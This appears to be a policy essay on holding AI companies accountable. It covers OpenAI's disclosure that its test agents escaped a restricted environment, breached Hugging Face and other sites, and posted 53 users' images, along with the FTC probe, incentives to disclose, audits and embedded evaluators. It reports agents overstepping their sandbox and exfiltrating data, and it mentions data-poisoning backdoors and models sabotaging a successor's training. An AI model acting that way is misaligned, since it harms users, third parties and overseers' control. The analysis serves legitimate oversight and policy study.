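Attention can matter even when k is zero. If journalists and customers decide that a company has dealt with its "safety problem" by adding a switch, they may stop asking about its agents, which lowers w2. A data scandal could also raise w2 by leading reporters to ask what else the company's systems have been doing.

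### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI first saw this mainly as a security breach, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which is an alignment failure. OpenAI began searching its records for similar cases, working backwards month by month.

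On 25 September, OpenAI reported an incident that involved its own users. Agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Most of that data did not come from users, but in 53 cases the agents had taken images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites.

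Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) described the same people as having agreed to training. ChatGPT's training setting is on by default, so some of them may never have known it existed.

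It is hard to judge how serious the leak was. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. The leak would matter far more if the images were photos of people's rashes than if they were AI-generated cartoons. The Brussels Times could not establish whether the reported figure of 53 referred to images or to users, who might each have uploaded several.

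The links were unlisted, so people were unlikely to stumble on the images, but anyone with a link could presumably view the image. OpenAI had persuaded the hosting sites to remove most of the images by the time of its announcement. The leak was small compared with the 370,000 Grok conversations that public links exposed.

OpenAI also said that it could not trace the images back to accounts. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, the company removes account details before training, then runs a filter that takes out names, contact details and account numbers. This made it harder for a stranger to identify who had uploaded an image, but OpenAI presumably can't warn that person either, so someone who once gave ChatGPT a photo of their passport has no way to learn whether it was among the 53 leaked images.

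Mills described this as the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data. The Brussels Times made the broader claim that it was the first known security incident at OpenAI to affect user data, which overlooks the leak of payment details in March 2023.

### The advice to opt out, and the work on the cause

Barrett responded to the leak within four days with instructions for keeping chats out of AI training, and Constantin told readers which ChatGPT setting to switch off. This advice is sensible for individuals, because images they upload after opting out should stay out of the training data that these agents sent to other sites.

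Advising users to opt out would protect few people. ChatGPT's opt-out doesn't cover earlier conversations. Even if 10% of users followed the advice and the agents picked images at random, a repeat of the leak would involve about 48 images instead of 53. The agents would be just as likely to send data to outside websites or damage a company like Hugging Face, whose systems aren't affected by ChatGPT's settings.

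Opting out of training also does not cover the agents that people use themselves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, told Mills it was "certainly plausible" that an agent working for a business could reveal sensitive information while carrying out an instruction. Keeping business data out of training would not prevent such a leak, because the agent needs the information to do its job.

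OpenAI's own measures addressed the cause more directly. The company said it had secured its research systems, tested them for ways that data could leak, and added monitoring. It had also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The agents had posted the images before OpenAI introduced the safeguards that followed the Hugging Face breach.

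OpenAI also paused some training, though less than the summary of Constantin's article implies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped a significant number of research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard.

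Axios published this on 18 August, more than five weeks before OpenAI disclosed the images to the public, so anger about them cannot have caused the pause. OpenAI had been worried about the hacking abilities of its new Astra model. In *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, Walker (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced on 28 September that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. Walker does not connect that decision with the images either.

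The table compares what the various measures could do about a similar leak.

| Measure | Would it keep users' images off other sites? | Would it make agents behave better? |
|---|---|---|
| One user opts out | Only that user's later uploads | No |
| The company moves to opt-in | Yes, for everyone who does not agree | No |
| The company removes names and account details | No, but the owners are harder to identify | No |
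| The company stops research agents from sending data out | Yes, if the block works | No, but they can do less damage |
| The company pauses the training | While the pause lasts | Only if it uses the time to fix the problem |
| The company trains models not to take such shortcuts | Probably | Yes, if the training carries over to new tasks |

Moving to opt-in would have done far more than telling people about a switch. If 90% of users' images were available for training under an opt-out rule and 10% under an opt-in rule, the same agents would have posted about six images under opt-in instead of 53. This is the best reply to the claim that consent is a distraction from AI safety, because consent determines how much personal data a badly behaved agent can reach. But consent doesn't make such an agent less likely, and better consent would not have helped most of the organisations that OpenAI's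 agents affected.

### The FTC's inquiry

These incidents also had legal consequences. On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, citing press reports about AI companies' security incidents. The next day a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks, as Walker reported.

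On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, demanding documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the same day that the company was presenting its planned stock market listing to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

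Investigators in the inquiry can read internal documents about safeguards, which complaints about terms of service usually don't make possible. In the model, this raises w2, because someone outside the company now examines the less visible work. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies tend to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so this is not a forecast, but redesigning a model would go well beyond anything Zoom or Google conceded to their critics.

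The FTC's authority covers unfair and deceptive practices, and a company can avoid a charge of deception by doing what it promised or by promising less. Detailed safety commitments give investigators more to check than vague ones, so an inquiry of this kind could lead companies to make less informative public statements.

The FTC must have started its inquiry for some reason other than to punish OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face breach. Walker reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its launch to the summer.

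The disclosures probably did affect what the government did next. The subpoenas covered incidents, and Curi described them as one of several steps the Trump administration took to show firmness after the companies' models hacked websites. A few days earlier, after learning that Anthropic's models had misused government systems, the administration had told the whole industry to report and fix such incidents immediately.

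The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A company might reasonably worry that if it publicised an incident to avoid being called deceptive, he would call it alarmist instead.

### Does punishment make companies disclose less?

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into somebody's website. If the developer discloses the break-in, it will lose $20 million through lawsuits and cancelled contracts. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that someone else will find out, in which case it will lose $100 million because it will also look dishonest. Secrecy has an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer discloses.

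Now suppose that after a wave of lawsuits, disclosure costs $40 million and nothing else has changed. The developer keeps quiet, because secrecy has an expected cost of only $30 million. If courts and regulators had also doubled the cost of being caught hiding a problem, secrecy would have an expected cost of 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, and the developer would still disclose. It would also disclose if, instead, the chance of discovery rose to 50%, since secrecy would then have an expected cost of $50 million. Harsher treatment therefore discourages disclosure mainly when it falls only on companies that come forward.

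The FTC's inquiry makes it riskier for a company to admit an incident, but it also makes hiding one harder, because the agency can demand documents and testimony. Outside researchers were finding incidents too. Transluce said it had uncovered details about OpenAI agents that breached an Australian government website. In 2026, trying to hide an incident was probably unwise if it had left traces on other people's computers, but an incident confined to a company's own systems would have been much easier to conceal.

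A bigger danger is that companies will stop looking for incidents. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* reports that by early October OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. A company that never ran such a search could truthfully say it knew of no incidents. If every incident a company finds brings another lawsuit, its managers have less reason to pay for the search, which in the model is a cut in w2.

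The public can also misread the number of incidents companies report. If one developer has 100 incidents and finds 60, while another has 200 and finds 20, the first will look three times as dangerous even though it is safer and more careful.

In a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that units whose nurses thought better of their managers had higher recorded error rates. She concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding is a good reason not to rank AI companies by how many incidents they admit.

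American aviation has had a way to reduce the fear of reporting since the 1970s. Pilots can send confidential accounts of unsafe events to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

AI companies could hardly expect the immunity given to pilots who report their mistakes. Pilots usually report mistakes that harmed nobody, but OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face should be able to claim for its losses however promptly OpenAI disclosed what happened. A smaller fine for early disclosure, with full compensation for victims, would be easier to defend than immunity.

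### Corrective work after the disclosures

So far there is little sign that punishment has made companies stop disclosing incidents. OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations by 25 September and more than 100 by 2 October, after the Hugging Face lawsuit and the FTC's confirmation. This is weak evidence, because many of those organisations might have noticed the activity anyway and the subpoenas had not yet gone out. A more cautious company might also keep announcing incidents but give fewer details. OpenAI's silence about what the images showed could be an example, though it may have had other reasons.

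The disclosures also led to useful work. OpenAI shared technical findings with the affected organisations to help them investigate. Axios reported that after OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI's admission probably encouraged Anthropic to look, or at least to publish what it found. Other developers benefit from this openness, but the company that discloses first faces most of the lawsuits and bad publicity.

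OpenAI would have wanted to fix some of these problems even if it had kept them secret, because agents that escape a research environment threaten the company. But once it promised regular updates, reporters could ask how the review was going, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to admit that the review was slower than the company wanted.

The corrective work also protected users' data. Controls that stop a research agent from sending files to other websites keep users' uploads private, whatever their settings. This is how the model works when k is negative, except that here pressure over agents improved privacy. Meanwhile, OpenAI continued to train on consumers' uploads by default.

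Almost everything known about these safeguards comes from OpenAI. Outsiders could see that it had not released GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule, but they could not test whether its new monitoring would catch another agent posting someone's photos.

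## Ways to make companies' concessions checkable

Lawmakers and a few AI companies have begun to let outsiders check claims about safeguards, such as OpenAI's, through either more published information or inspections inside the companies.

### Public summaries of training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of what they trained on. They fill in a form from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Among other things, they must name the largest websites they scraped.

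Two of the form's questions concern users: whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products, which for Google would include Search. But a developer that trained on a thousand chats gives the same "yes" as one that trained on a billion, and the form has no question about whether the developer respected opt-outs.

The Commission wants the summaries to help people enforce copyright and data protection law, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission's AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained that power only in August 2026. The office checks whether a summary is complete, not whether each entry matches the training data. Developers have until August 2027 to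 publish summaries for models they released before the rule began.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, is similar. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The topics include the data's sources and whether it contains personal information, but none deals specifically with chats. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general ban on unfair business practices.

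xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It relied on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports, which protect free speech, property and due process. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)). He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, a point that Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) stresses. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a ruling by the end of the year.

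xAI has a point about secrecy, since a detailed list of sources would help its rivals. But a high-level summary probably reveals little that a competitor could use. Unfortunately, a summary that vague is also hard to check. It is most useful when it forces a company to make a definite statement, because regulators can punish a false answer more easily than silence.

### Orders to delete a model

After a company is caught misusing people's data, the FTC can make it destroy what it built with that data. The best-known case began in 2019, when NBC News reported that the photo storage app Ever had used customers' photos to develop face recognition software to sell to other organisations. The FTC later alleged that the app's owner, Everalbum, had misled people about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept photos from deactivated accounts after promising to delete them.

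In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum agreed to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos, along with many of the photos. It had 90 days to do this and had to confirm it in a sworn statement. It paid no fine. The order may have had little effect on the company, which had already closed its app, Ever, and renamed itself Paravision, and which said its latest software did not use Ever customers' data.

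The FTC has since required similar deletions from WW (formerly Weight Watchers), whose app had collected children's data without their parents' permission, and from Amazon's Ring, whose staff had watched customers' private videos. In 2023 it also made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete images and algorithms from a face recognition system that had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves.

No company has yet had to delete a large chatbot model under such an order, but the threat could still matter. If replacing a model would cost $1 billion, a 2% chance of having to delete it adds $20 million to a company's expected legal costs. That is twice the value of the customers' documents in the earlier invented example of the rule about when companies give way.

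But the FTC might hesitate to destroy a model that millions of people use because a few thousand opted-out chats had slipped into its training data. Deletion is also hard to define. A company could train a new model on the old one's answers before deleting it, and the new model would keep much of what the old one had learned. Lawyers could dispute whether the new model was built on the original data.

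### State laws on safety promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bans materially false statements about those risks and about whether the developer is following its framework. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers, which helps because employees are the most likely to know that a company has broken its promises.

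Outsiders have already tried to use a published framework in this way. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model did not need the safeguards. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published the framework, but the group had no power to inspect the company and settle the matter.

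New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, and a reputation for breaking safety law would probably cost the company more than the fine.

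These laws barely address consent. California's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report the 53 leaked images.

Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors may find things that users, reporters and even regulators would miss, but their usefulness will depend heavily on who chooses and pays them.

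In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a way to make pollution audits more accurate at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally picked and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

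Auditing AI is much harder than measuring pollution because there is no agreed way to measure alignment. An auditor who favors the company therefore has even more room to be lenient.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Most inspection inside AI companies is voluntary until the Illinois audits begin. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a British MP asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Five days later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

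In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given a team from the independent evaluator METR "employee-like access". It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six METR employees got company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require redactions.

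The first results came on 5 November. The nonprofit METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative.

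METR was still able to publish an unwelcome opinion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers cannot easily judge whether METR is right, because much of the evidence is missing.

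Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked for the full assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December, though its head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Refusing that request because of competitors would be hard to justify, since the committee would not publish the copy.

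OpenAI's programme is more restricted. Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). For example, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

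OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research gave its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce gave its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's terms for its November work at Anthropic.

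| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, and anything employees say that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
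| What the assessor can say about this | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How redactions or OpenAI's refusal to confirm something limited its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these limits, because agents inside OpenAI's research systems hacked Hugging Face and leaked users' images. Transluce will, however, give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also refused payment from OpenAI, apart from computing costs and facilities.

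METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

Independence is a problem even for METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR staff's social ties with employees of AI companies and argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The second objection is stronger, because even a fully independent inspector can't do much once the company withdraws its access.

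Neither the OpenAI assessments nor METR's first Anthropic report covers whether the company honours users' training settings. This would be relatively easy to check. An assessor could pick 1,000 chats at random from people who had opted out and search the training data for them. If none turned up, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000) of such chats were in the training data, provided the search could recognise chats after the company had removed names and other details. Publishing the result would reveal no trade secrets.

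Outsiders could try a cruder version by opting out of training, typing invented phrases into a chatbot and checking whether a later model can complete them. Success would be strong evidence of a breach, but failure would prove little, since models rarely memorise text they have seen only once.

### Bargaining with data

Users could also demand checks on a company's concessions in exchange for their data. In *Data Leverage* (2021), Nicholas Vincent and four colleagues described three ways people can use the data they supply to pressure a technology company. They can withhold or delete it (a "data strike"), feed the company misleading data ("data poisoning"), or deliberately give their data to a competitor. The Unsplash photographers who uploaded 38% fewer pictures were in effect on an unorganised data strike.

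A data strike is hard to sustain against a company that already has the data. In May 2024, some programmers tried to delete or deface their answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, after it agreed to supply its content to OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. Chatbot users can withhold new conversations more easily, but losing a few million chats would barely affect a company that has a billion a month, unless those chats came from people whose work it especially needed, such as programmers.

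Poisoning training data takes fewer people. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could make language models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. Needing so few documents also makes poisoning a bad way to demand safer AI, because protesters would be practising an attack that criminals could also use.

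A trade union is probably the most promising model. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that requires film studios to tell writers when material they are given was generated by AI. The writers did not win a ban on training, but their union can take a studio to arbitration if it fails to disclose. A similar contract for data could let an organisation representing users appoint someone to run the 1,000-chat test every year. Artists, publishers or the staff of a large business customer could organise this more easily than ordinary chatbot users.

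### Asking the public how models should behave

People can influence AI companies without protesting if the companies ask them what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic turned the popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a small version of Claude on it. It compared this model with a similar one trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

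The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well on language and maths. Anthropic called this method Collective Constitutional AI. The company kept control of Claude's constitution, but added a principle on disability rights from this work when it trained Claude 3 in 2024.

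OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible replies to contentious questions. It then compared their choices with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Most of the choices agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and declined to change others.

These promises are easier to check than promises about data, because anyone with an account can ask the chatbot a question and compare the answer with the published rules. A thousand people can also represent a population better than the users who complain on X in a given week. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. They did not ask the public in either exercise to decide anything that might have cost the company a lot of money, such as whether to train on chats by default.

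### Three views of the public's role

People who favour public pressure can argue first that alignment researchers have no special authority to decide whether a company may train on somebody's therapy chat. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) similarly argues that transparency laws let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". Pressure has also worked in some important cases. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained, and Anthropic redesigned its misuse monitoring after customers objected to its storage rule. Public alarm also contributed to Altman's promise to let the assessors in, which he made after the Hugging Face attack had frightened people.

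A second view is that checking the most serious risks requires experts with legal powers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model could do great damage inside a company long before release, when no customer would be there to complain. For instance, it could sabotage the training of its successor. Outside experts who test only the finished model would come too late. And if inspection is voluntary, a company can narrow or end it when the findings get uncomfortable.

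Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it sells or supplies the expertise. Cotra (2026) raises a more serious difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She supports a role for outside evaluators, but thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for "auditing" to mean much, because there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. If she is right, an auditor's certificate would be little more than an opinion, and other researchers would need the evidence behind it. Anthropic's redactions show that even a fairly open company is far from providing that evidence.

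The third view is that public pressure sends effort to the wrong places, which has a precedent at the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1987 the agency published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by risk. They found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than their own risk estimates. Toxic waste dumps got a lot of attention, while radon in homes, which they considered much more dangerous, got little.

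AI companies could make the same mistake by improving consent screens while neglecting agents that nobody sees. Some demands might also make models less safe, as when Anthropic let business customers go without stored data while they waited for its new monitoring system. However, the public may reasonably care about more than the number of people harmed. Someone can object to a company reading their chats even if it never hurts anyone. The third view also needs evidence that companies take effort away from safety after an outcry, and nobody has published any.

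### What evidence would separate them

The views make different predictions, and events over the next few years could test some of them.

| What to measure | If public pressure works | If experts need legal powers | If pressure misdirects effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent on agent safety after an outcry over data | It rises | It changes little | It falls |
| Serious problems that Illinois auditors find from 2028 | Users and reporters had already exposed most of them | Most are new to the public | Many are in areas the company neglected while answering complaints |
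| What a company does after a critical report from a voluntary assessor | It fixes the problem once the report is public | It delays or ends the access unless the law stops it | It fixes whatever made headlines, even if something else was worse |

The first row would be the most direct test, but it needs a comparison, because staff time on agent safety at OpenAI probably rose after the Hugging Face attack regardless of what customers thought about their data. Researchers would have to compare a company facing an outcry over consent with a similar company that faced none, for several months before and after the outcry. An embedded assessor could collect these figures if the company agreed not to redact them.
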